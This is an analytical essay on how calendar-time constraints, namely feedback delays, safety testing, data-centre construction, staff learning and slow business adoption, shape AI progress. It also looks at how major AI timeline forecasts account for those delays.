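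Critics of his argument can start with the many people who use AI at the same time. Reed says that contact with the world must happen "in serial time", but his premises show only that models need a lot of it. If a company wants to know which answers to customers' complaints work, a million customers can provide a million results in a day. The number of users stops helping when each result takes a long time to arrive. If a model needs n rounds of learning, and the result of each round takes time d to appear, learning takes at least

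n × d

Ten rounds take ten days if customers respond within a day, and twenty years if the measure is whether a new company survives for two years. A developer could shorten each round by using early signs instead, such as sales in the first month. But that brings back Goodhart's problem, because high early sales don't always mean a company will last.

Simulation can replace real-world experience where people know the rules, as it did for AlphaZero in chess. It works less well for markets, as Reed says, because simulating a market requires predicting how people will react to something they have never seen. Replays of past use have the same weakness, because they can't show how users would have responded if the model had behaved differently.

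Skills learned on tasks that are easy to check may also carry over to other tasks. The best recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at least 62.7% at its highest setting. Reed wrote in May that he had seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes well. A jump this large is evidence that newer models can learn quickly in a new setting. But the games give fast feedback and have fixed rules, so they don't show how well a model would learn to run a company.

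Reed also points out that at one company, Mechanize, a single engineer spends a week building each practice environment to fix one observed weakness in a model. He takes this as a sign that progress will be piecemeal, though many engineers, or AI agents, could do this work in parallel.

The argument is therefore strongest for work whose results take months or years to appear and have no reliable early signs. For other work, the time depends mostly on how many users the models have and whether those users let developers learn from the results.

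### Which delays could a developer drop?

If a test needs a week, no competitor can run the same test in a day. But a company can release the model without the test, or start the release before the result comes in. The table separates the time a step needs from the decision to wait for it.

| Delay | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Review before wide internal use of Mythos Preview | 24 hours | Anthropic could skip it |
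| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | OpenAI could have kept training |
| From the warning about Astra to its release | 4 weeks | OpenAI could have accepted more risk |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 19 days | The US government could have lifted its order sooner |
| Test of a week-long task | 1 week | A faster agent, or no test |
| Result that takes a year to appear | 1 year | Only a reliable early sign |

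OpenAI slowed Astra under its own rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, but the company's leaders can approve or reject the safeguards that its safety group recommends. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as possibly the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models over hacking risks. OpenAI slowed the model despite intense competition, so competitive pressure doesn't always remove such delays. The slowdown was only partial, as smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

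Other evidence points the other way. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested earlier models from the company. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic writes that it made its filters broad rather than precise so that it could launch sooner. The filters therefore blocked more harmless requests, and the company planned to refine them after the launch.

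Governments can impose delays that a company cannot end on its own. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It then trained a new filter that blocked, in over 99% of cases, the technique that had prompted the order, and restored access on July 1. Anthropic argued that much weaker models could have done what Fable 5 did with that technique.

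According to DW, an executive order from June 2026 sets up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government 30 days before release. If companies start those 30 days while their own tests are still running, the process delays release by less than a month.

A release delay slows AI research much less than it slows public access. During internal testing of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's researchers each generated more than twice as much text per day with it as they ever had with GPT-5.5. Pauses in training or internal use, such as OpenAI's in August, do slow research.

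Companies would face more pressure to drop the delays they choose, such as testing, if AI sped up everything else. In a six-month cycle with six weeks of testing that doesn't overlap with other work, skipping the tests would let a company release models only 1.3 times as often. If the other 20 weeks shrank to two, testing would take up three quarters of the cycle, and skipping it would let the company release models four times as often.

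## How quickly can organizations learn and build?

The longest delays in AI development depend on institutions, which have to finance and build data centers, train new staff and change how their customers work. A company can save time by skipping a test, but it has to wait for chips before it can train a model on them. Companies built data centers faster in 2026 than forecasters had expected. Automated researchers could avoid much of the learning time in laboratories, but businesses that use AI will probably need years to reorganize around it.

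### Why bigger projects take longer

In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that laboratories' computing power would soon grow more slowly, because bigger projects take longer to finish. It estimated the lead time, from planning a new model to releasing it, at different levels of spending.

| Spending on compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
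| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Pay for a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Renting is quick because cloud companies already own the chips. A developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips often has to put up a new building and find enough electricity for it. The largest US power plants have taken two to six years to build. A $300 billion order could exceed what existing chip factories can make. The estimates imply about one extra year for every tenfold increase in compute.

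Longer projects would matter less if a company could order a thousandfold expansion today and wait only once. Epoch AI expects investors to refuse to fund this, because nobody knows what so many chips would earn. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for a smaller expansion and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next, so each round of building has to wait for the one before.

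Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, for example, had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to around 2035.

Going from $15 billion to a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases, but lead times that grow by a year per tenfold increase can delay it by about five years because the extra time adds up over successive rounds of investment. In a simplified calculation, each round multiplies the stock by 2.2 and starts only when the last one has finished. The first round takes a year. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so each round takes about four months longer than the one before. The company needs a little over five rounds, which would take 5.3 years if every round took a year and 9.3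 years with the growing lead times. Starting from mid-2025, it would reach a trillion dollars in late 2034 instead of late 2030.

The result depends on how fast lead times grow. Epoch AI thinks each tenfold increase might add only four months, in which case the same calculation gives early 2032. Developers can also build faster than usual. xAI finished its first Colossus data center, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, when one to two years was typical.

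The argument applies more to a laboratory's total supply of chips than to its largest training run, which uses only some of them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a leading run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. That total was growing 2.3-fold a year, while the largest runs were growing four- to fivefold. If the total kept growing at that rate and the largest runs grew 4.5-fold a year, a single run would need all the chips in the world after about five and a half years. The practical limit would come much sooner, because companies also need chips for customers and experiments. For a laboratory that puts a growing share of its chips into training, the first effect of slow construction would be a shortage of chips for research.

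### Building in 2026

So far growth has sped up. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The 2025 forecast had extrapolated 2.2-fold growth. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centers also roughly tripled during 2025.

Construction has been quick too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Colossus 2 in Tennessee had no working chips in February 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to have the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s by July 2026. In its 2025 article, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 it expected the site in January 2028. It also expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. That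 pause applies only to the size of the largest site, and companies are building many sites at once.

The evidence on financing is the strongest evidence against the 2025 argument. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in data centers, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders paid for chips and buildings in return for a claim on future rent, and two suppliers that profit from the project, Google and Broadcom, agreed to cover part of the losses if the rent stops. Lenders arranged much of this financing before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, so they didn't wait to see what the previous expansion had earned. The plan also covered five data center projects, most with different developers, that could proceed at the same time.

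Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term, but an article in The Information calls capital the main bottleneck. It cites costs of up to $50 billion for a gigawatt of capacity and almost $7 trillion to meet one projection of demand for 2030. Both could be right. The Anthropic deals show that lenders will risk tens of billions on a young company, but they are little evidence of whether trillions could be raised.

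The uncertainty that Epoch AI described remains, though. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that laboratories often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic had too little capacity in early 2026, and its paying customers ran into usage limits and outages.

A year of fast building also doesn't rule out a slowdown later, when laboratories need new chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which lets them grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share. In its example, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have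 to more than double its yearly spending on chips and data centers, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. The pace of building in 2026 therefore suggests that the slowdown will come later than the 2025 article implied, perhaps around the end of the decade.

### Adding people to a late project

A laboratory that has the chips also needs people who know how to use them. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which became known as Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the project, and the people who teach them would otherwise be finishing it. More people also have to coordinate with each other. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling a team from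 ten to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

Suppose ten engineers have four months of work left, or 40 person-months, and their manager adds ten more engineers. For three months the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the experienced engineers' time, so the team finishes only 15 person-months of work. After that, all twenty spend a quarter of their time coordinating, so they complete 15 person-months of work each month and finish after 4.7 months instead of four. If the team had started with a year of work left, the extra people would have saved two months. Brooks's law therefore limits sudden expansion, but a company that hires well ahead of its needs can still gain a lot.

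Much of the knowledge about large clusters can't be taught to newcomers because nobody in the company has it yet. At the rate Meta saw when it trained Llama 3.1, about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, a test cluster of 16 chips would break down once every four months. Meta's cluster of 16,384 chips broke down every three hours. Engineers can rehearse known failures on a small cluster, but they will first encounter many others on a large one. Practice helps, as Meta's progress from OPT-175B to Llama 3.1 showed. The cloud company CoreWeave told investors in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get new hardware working, and by the end of that year it needed only weeks.

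A company can't learn to run a million-chip data center until it has one. If it expects its first in 2028, it can't start learning in 2026, no matter how many engineers it hires.

### What copies of an AI system would not have to learn

Automated researchers would avoid most of the time spent training newcomers, because copies of one model share weights (parameters) and can start with the same logs and context (the text a model can read while it works). In the example above, the work would take 2.7 months instead of 4.7 if the ten newcomers were productive from the first day and took up nobody's time.

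A new copy of a model needs some time to read the logs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a finding from September 2026 that the response delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the history a new copy has to read would make the wait about four times as long. For Anthropic's Claude 5, the delay grows almost in proportion to the length, so the wait would only about double. Both waits are short compared with the months a human engineer might need.

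Copies would still have to coordinate. Among 200,000 copies there are 20 billion pairs, and even if very few pairs ever need to exchange anything, somebody has to divide the work and combine the results. Coordination is one of the two bottlenecks in Trammell's account of AI research.

Sharing weights also doesn't give copies of a model knowledge that nobody has gained yet. One copy's experience of running a new cluster could reach all the others within hours, whereas human engineers would spread it through meetings and staff moves over months. But no copy could gain that experience until the cluster was running. Human engineers also know things that were never logged, such as which warnings to ignore. And a newly trained replacement doesn't inherit its predecessor's weights, so it knows only what was in its training data or what it can read in the logs.

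### The case for slow diffusion

Businesses and their staff, most of them outside laboratories, also have to learn to use AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also changed society profoundly.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to effect into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, and companies build products with it. Individual users then learn when and how the products help. Finally, organizations and laws change to make full use of the technology. Each stage has its own speed limit, and people set the limits in the last two. Staff change their habits slowly, and organizational and legal change often needs many people to agree, which is slower still and much harder to predict. *A guide to understanding AI as normal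 technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the cost of keeping it is obvious.

Electrification is the usual historical example. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, many owners only replaced the engine with an electric motor, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter buildings. To get those gains, somebody had to think of the new layout, and owners had to scrap factories that still worked.

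The economic historian Paul David measured how long factories took to adopt electric motors. According to a summary by Buteau, the motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, nearly twenty years after the first central power stations opened. They reached half about forty years after the electrical age began. Productivity growth then rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s. Steam was also slow. An article published by the IMF (2025) cites research by Nicholas Crafts, which found that the gains from steam came only after 1830.

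A few famous cases can't establish a rule. The economist Paul Krugman agrees that electrification is a good example, but he gives equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which had no radical new technology behind it, and to the gains from information technology in the 1990s, which ended disappointingly early. The date a new technology arrives is therefore a poor guide to when, or how much, productivity will grow.

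### How far businesses have got

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. In November 2025 it widened the question from producing goods or services to any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that, on the wider question, 17.3% of businesses used AI that month and 24.6% did by early October 2026. At that rate, the share would reach half in about three years. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates from the same survey that 40.7% of larger firms, those with at least 250 employees, use AI.

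Using AI is different from reorganizing around it, and most firms report little effect so far. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the Census survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. About 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

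Narayanan made a similar calculation for the United States in a talk at the World Bank. About 40% of adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it. He estimated that this raised labor productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies a gain of about 25% in each hour that involved AI.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Critics of the slow view reply that AI has already spread faster than earlier technologies. Electric power needed new wiring and machines in every building, while anybody with a phone can use a chatbot. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that 41% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, three years after the launch of ChatGPT. Payment records give a higher figure for businesses than the Census does. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites data from the payments company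 Ramp showing that 55.9% of its customers paid for an AI product in September 2026, though these customers may not be typical.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deployment is not the same as diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but that doesn't show how many of them use it for anything important. Their best example is OpenAI's "thinking" models, which take longer to answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released the first one, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

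That example also shows how quickly a developer can remove some of the barriers. With GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the right model automatically, so users didn't have to learn anything new, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that use of thinking models rose dramatically.

A more capable AI system might remove larger barriers in the same way. Electric motors couldn't design the new factory layout, but an AI system might study how an office works, write software to connect the office's tools and train the staff. New companies could also start with AI doing most of the work and compete with older ones that reorganize slowly. Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use was higher at younger firms, which is consistent with this. The Economist's *The AI boom* acknowledges that a technology able to do almost any task a typical person can might break the historical pattern.

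This reply is plausible for delays that come from a shortage of skill or attention. It is less plausible for delays that come from waiting for someone with authority to act or for evidence to appear. An AI system can write the case for a new drug rule in minutes, but a legislature or an agency has to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the real bottlenecks are often of this kind, and that better technical design can't overcome them. They also think that in competitive fields such as legal services, faster work may only lead each side to produce more of it. They acknowledge in a footnote, however, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

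How fast AI spreads then depends on how many of the delays come from steps that need human permission. No adoption survey measures that, and current adoption figures come from a period when AI could do only part of most jobs.

### Capability dates and impact dates

Slow diffusion matters a great deal for forecasts of impact dates, when a kind of work has changed, but little for forecasts of capability dates, when a system exists that could do that work. Suppose a developer finishes a system in 2030 that can do nearly all office work. The capability date is 2030 however quickly businesses respond. The impact date is 2033 if businesses need three years to reorganize, and around 2070 if they need as long as factories took to adapt to electricity.

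Forecasters define transformative AI by its effects, so a forecast of its arrival should date those effects. Cotra uses the computation needed to train a suitable model as a proxy, which dates the capability instead. Two forecasters can therefore agree about the technology and still give dates decades apart if only one of them is dating its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so an impressive new model isn't evidence against their view. Similarly, a survey that finds little effect on productivity is weak evidence about when a more capable model will arrive.

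In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects AI to help with much early-stage biology by the end of the decade. But any drug that regulators approve through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development, so AI's contribution is unlikely to reach patients by then under current rules. Software has far fewer such delays. AI research has fewer still because the laboratory that builds a model is also its first user, so slow adoption elsewhere doesn't directly hold up its research.

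Slow adoption by businesses could delay AI progress indirectly, because customers pay for the next data center. So far, developers have not needed the whole economy to change. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about fivefold in the first months of 2026, to more than $47 billion according to Epoch AI, even though most firms elsewhere in the economy still reported no effect on productivity. Demand for coding tools and agents drove much of that growth. Trillion-dollar clusters would need far more revenue. Epoch AI says compute can keep quadrupling only if AI speeds up economic growth. If that is right, how quickly ordinary businesses learn to use AI would also start to affect when new capabilities arrive.

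## How have timeline forecasts included time?

The best-known forecasts calculate when developers will have enough compute and good enough algorithms, but most leave out the delays along the way. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, did not begin simulating the leading developer's training run until August 2026. Earlier forecasters, if they allowed for delays, usually applied a penalty for research done in parallel or used their judgment to adjust the final answer.

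### Biological Anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast, Biological Anchors, converts one kind of time into compute. An AI system that does months of work may have to learn to plan over months, so Cotra estimated training compute separately for planning horizons of seconds, weeks and years. Davidson explains in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy that a model with a long horizon would do the equivalent of months of thinking on each training example. A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, so a one-month horizon makes the training run that many times as large as a ten-second one. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that increase takes almost ten years.

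Biological Anchors treats long tasks as something developers can handle with more chips, but in reinforcement learning, long tasks also take calendar time. If tasks last a day and each update can use tasks started up to eight updates earlier, 1,000 updates take at least 125 days on any number of chips. Biological Anchors would count only the computation.

The choice of horizon had little effect on Cotra's final date. According to Astral Codex Ten, her highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out. Keeping only the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimate.

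Cotra also left out growth in the length of training runs, which made her forecast too slow. In 2025, John Crox checked the early forecasts against data from Epoch AI, which showed effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes 3.9 years, compared with 4.5 years without the 1.4-fold yearly growth in run length.

Cotra's largest error concerned algorithms. She started from a study in which the computation needed for a given result halved every 16 months, and lengthened this to 2.5 years because she expected slower progress on a transformative task. Her rate implies that efficiency improves about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI measured threefold. A fixed rate includes whatever waiting researchers did in the past, but it can't change if sequential experiments start to hold research back or AI takes over the work. Her median date for transformative AI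 was around 2053, which now looks far too late, so the progress she underestimated mattered much more than the waits she left out.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 model forecasts the length of "takeoff", the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. A simple version of the model divides this distance by the growth rate of effective compute. Without any help from AI, effective compute grows about threefold a year, and takeoff lasts eight years.

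The full simulation gives 12 years with more careful assumptions about human investment, and 5 years when AI also speeds up research and economic growth. Davidson then ran it many times with randomly drawn inputs, which gave a median of 2.9 years.

The simulation includes some delays. A "stepping on toes" parameter, like the exponent λ for crowded research, makes each researcher less productive when more of them work at once. Better chip designs take time to reach the market because manufacturers may have to upgrade or build factories first. Davidson also guessed that world spending on AI chips would double only about every three years once investors had seen AI's potential. He based this partly on how long chip factories take to build and how fast munitions production has grown in wartime.

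The definitions leave out other delays. AI "could readily" automate a task if companies could make the necessary changes within a year, so that milestone may be dated up to a year before anyone uses AI for the task. The compute threshold for full automation is also set as if experts had already had two to five years to experiment with that much compute. But in the simulation, AI reaches each level of ability as soon as the largest training run is big enough. Developers can do some of the experimenting while compute is still growing, but they have little time for it in the fastest simulations, where takeoff lasts a few months.

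Davidson then adjusted the results by eye, because the model left out delays in training and deploying AI systems. The table shows the length of takeoff before and after his adjustment.

| Percentile | Simulation | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years |

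The fastest takeoffs became even faster because Davidson also allowed for sudden jumps in ability, which shorten takeoff and which the simulation can't represent. The two corrections partly cancel out, so the table doesn't show how many months he added for delays.

He expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation, because he thought AI would increase software research more than tenfold at a time when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. He did not analyze retraining, which could slow this last stage the most, until 2025.

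Epoch AI's GATE (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the whole economy, links effective compute to automated tasks in a similar way. In GATE, investment becomes more expensive when it grows quickly, so calendar time enters mainly through the pace of building. Its median settings put full automation in 2034. GATE sets no minimum time for a training run or a chain of experiments. This omission matters most after AI has automated AI research, a period that neither GATE nor Davidson's 2023 model was mainly designed to forecast.

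### AI 2027

*AI 2027* makes calendar time part of its formula. For each step between two levels of ability, Lifland and his co-authors estimated how long human researchers would need on their own. They then divided this by a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research:

calendar time = human-only time / multiplier

The multiplier rises during each step. If it grows by a constant percentage for each year of human-only progress, from m₁ to m₂, a step that would take people H years lasts

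H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

In the last step, H is 95 years and the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000, so the step takes about two months. A training run of today's length would take longer.

The division also shortens any waiting included in the human-only time. If people would need to train 30 models in sequence during those 95 years, at three months each, the formula cuts each run to about nine hours at the start of the step and about one hour at the end. That is possible only if the actual runs become hundreds or thousands of times shorter.

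One of the scenario's authors has said that the multipliers already allowed for bottlenecks. If so, sequential experiments affect the forecast through the authors' judgment about the multipliers. But the AI Futures Project wrote in August 2026 that until recently it had not accounted for the time needed to retrain models during takeoff.

At the median settings, each doubling of the multiplier after a "superhuman coder" arrived took only about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, an endless series of them takes 3.3 years in total.

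### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced this method with the AI Futures Model, which simulates research directly instead of estimating how long humans alone would take to reach the milestones after the superhuman coder. The simulation combines coding labor, compute for experiments, and research taste (the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them).

Human and AI coders share the coding tasks. AI takes over more tasks as it improves, and plentiful work on one task makes up for only a little of the shortage on another. The model then raises the total coding labor, L, to the power λ, with λ about 0.5, so a hundred times as many coders count as ten times as much labor. Experiment throughput, X, combines this with experiment compute, C:

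X = [α × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here ρ is about −0.155 by default, which makes labor and compute slight complements, and α is the weight on compute. Research effort is throughput multiplied by taste. The model's remaining equations turn that effort into better software and more capable AI:

- growth of software efficiency: dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort
- effective compute = training compute × S

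The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. More effective compute gives AI better taste and lets it automate more coding, which increases research effort again.

For illustration, suppose compute and labor have equal weight and the number of chips stays the same. A hundred times as much coding labor raises throughput 2.9-fold, 10,000 times as much raises it 6.7-fold, and unlimited coding labor would raise it about 87-fold. The forecasters were very unsure about this ceiling, with a 90% interval of 2 to about 200 times the normal pace of research.

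Taste has no such ceiling in the formula for research effort, so doubling it doubles effort with the same coders and chips. The model assumes the very best researchers get 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as a median researcher. Better taste can shorten a chain of slow experiments, since fewer steps are needed if each one achieves more. But the model measures experiments by the compute they use, and these equations don't make a researcher wait for a result before starting the next experiment.

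The new model moved forecasts back a long way. With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrived in December 2031. The older model put it in January 2027 if the length of tasks AI could do grew ever faster, and in September 2028 if it grew at a steady rate. Compared with January 2027, the delay of about five years had four sources:

- about two years from less help from AI before the milestone, partly because the old model left out diminishing returns to research and interpolated the speed-up wrongly
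- about one year from slower projected growth in a laboratory's chips and staff
- about one year from treating experiment compute as an input
- about one year from changes to other settings

Of these changes, only the ones for experiment compute, chips and staff have much to do with time limits, and they make up about two fifths of the delay.

Takeoff also became slower. In the median case, if only better taste drove progress after full automation, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings became shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as fast as in *AI 2027*.

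The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of an Automated Coder, an AI system that a company would rather keep than its entire human software staff. Lifland's own estimate was 60%, mainly because the model left out AI's help with chip research, chip production and the wider economy. He thought errors in the model probably made takeoff look too fast, but he gave more weight to these omissions.

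### Adding the training run

In the December 2025 version, better software immediately made AI more capable, because effective compute was training compute multiplied by the current software efficiency. In reality, a developer first has to train a model with the new methods.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days, and on day 50 its researchers find an algorithm that makes each operation worth twice as much. The December version would count 200 days' worth of the old computation on day 100, because it would treat past computation as if it had used the new algorithm. If the run switches to the new algorithm on day 50, it has only 150 days' worth by day 100 and needs another 25 days to reach 200. If the model can't switch algorithms partway through training, the developer has to start again.

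*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a change to the AI Futures Model, which now simulates the training run of the leading AI model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made the change while working on policies to slow AI development, because the earlier version could not properly model policies that reduce training compute. They report that the change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. This is closer to Davidson's theoretical estimate of a modest delay than to his spreadsheet result, in which retraining tripled the length of an explosion. The comparison is loose, though, because the AI Futures Model also includes growing compute.

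Simulating the training run didn't stop the forecasts from moving earlier. The table gives each forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mostly to faster progress on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can do. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the time horizon he expected an Automated Coder to need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

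In August the forecasters added two other ways of dating the Automated Coder, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. The simplest form of the second assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. If the speed-up is U₀ now and has to reach U, and U₀ − 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

D × log₂[(U − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were a twofold speed-up in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a 20-fold requirement. The formula gives about 21 months, ending in May 2028.

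An extrapolation like this has no term for training runs or reviews, but it partly accounts for them. Companies were already waiting for experiments and training runs during the period the trend covers, so its slope reflects those waits. The method becomes unreliable if other work speeds up but the waits don't.

The forecasters also clarified that their dates now assume AI development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government action to slow it. The forecast therefore leaves out delays from government orders, like the one that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 for 19 days, and from any tests that a company could choose to skip.

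### Halstead's allowance for unknown delays

Even with a simulated training run, the model contains far fewer steps than real AI research. Halstead gave the late addition of retraining as an example of what a model can miss, and suspected that other sequential bottlenecks were still missing. To allow for them, he gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum on the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (AI Futures Project).

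The rule affects only the simulations that would otherwise have finished sooner. If 20% of simulations finished within six months without the rule, about 15% would with it. A takeoff that would have lasted two years stays the same. Halstead doesn't derive either number from data on training or experiments, so the rule reflects how much he distrusts very fast takeoffs.

He made a larger correction to the slow takeoffs. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, he capped each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. This halved the share of takeoffs that last longer than five years. Both figures describe the simulations before he reweighted them to match his own forecast for the Automated Coder.

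Halstead also allowed for delays before the Automated Coder. He thought it plausible that AI's technical skill would improve faster than its reasoning or its alignment with what developers want, and that these would then hold coding back. He lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly because of other things the model might have missed.

### The November 2026 update

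In November the forecasters moved their dates earlier again, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. An AI researcher counts as superhuman when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before November, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, gave only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029.

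Their estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone is 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8). Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August model had given a speed-up that large by November 2026 a probability of less than 4%. The group reran the model without rebuilding it and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, so the treatment of training time stayed as it was in August. The table compares this method with several simple extrapolations.

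| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

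The earliest date comes from a method that simulates a training run. It also counts further speed-ups from automation, which most of the simple methods leave out. The simulations that passed the filter usually started with better AI. In the median one, AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026. Requiring the simulations to also match a smaller, 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the predictions slower.

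The filter depends heavily on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI caused half of the doubling, its speed-up would be 1.4-fold, and the filter would select different simulations. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

The forecast also leaves little time for long development cycles. If a new base model takes five to six months, as gw estimated for OpenAI, only about two more generations fit between the update and the end of 2027. Either those two generations would have to be enough, or improvements to existing models would have to supply much of the progress. The evidence on reinforcement learning since 2024 makes the latter plausible.

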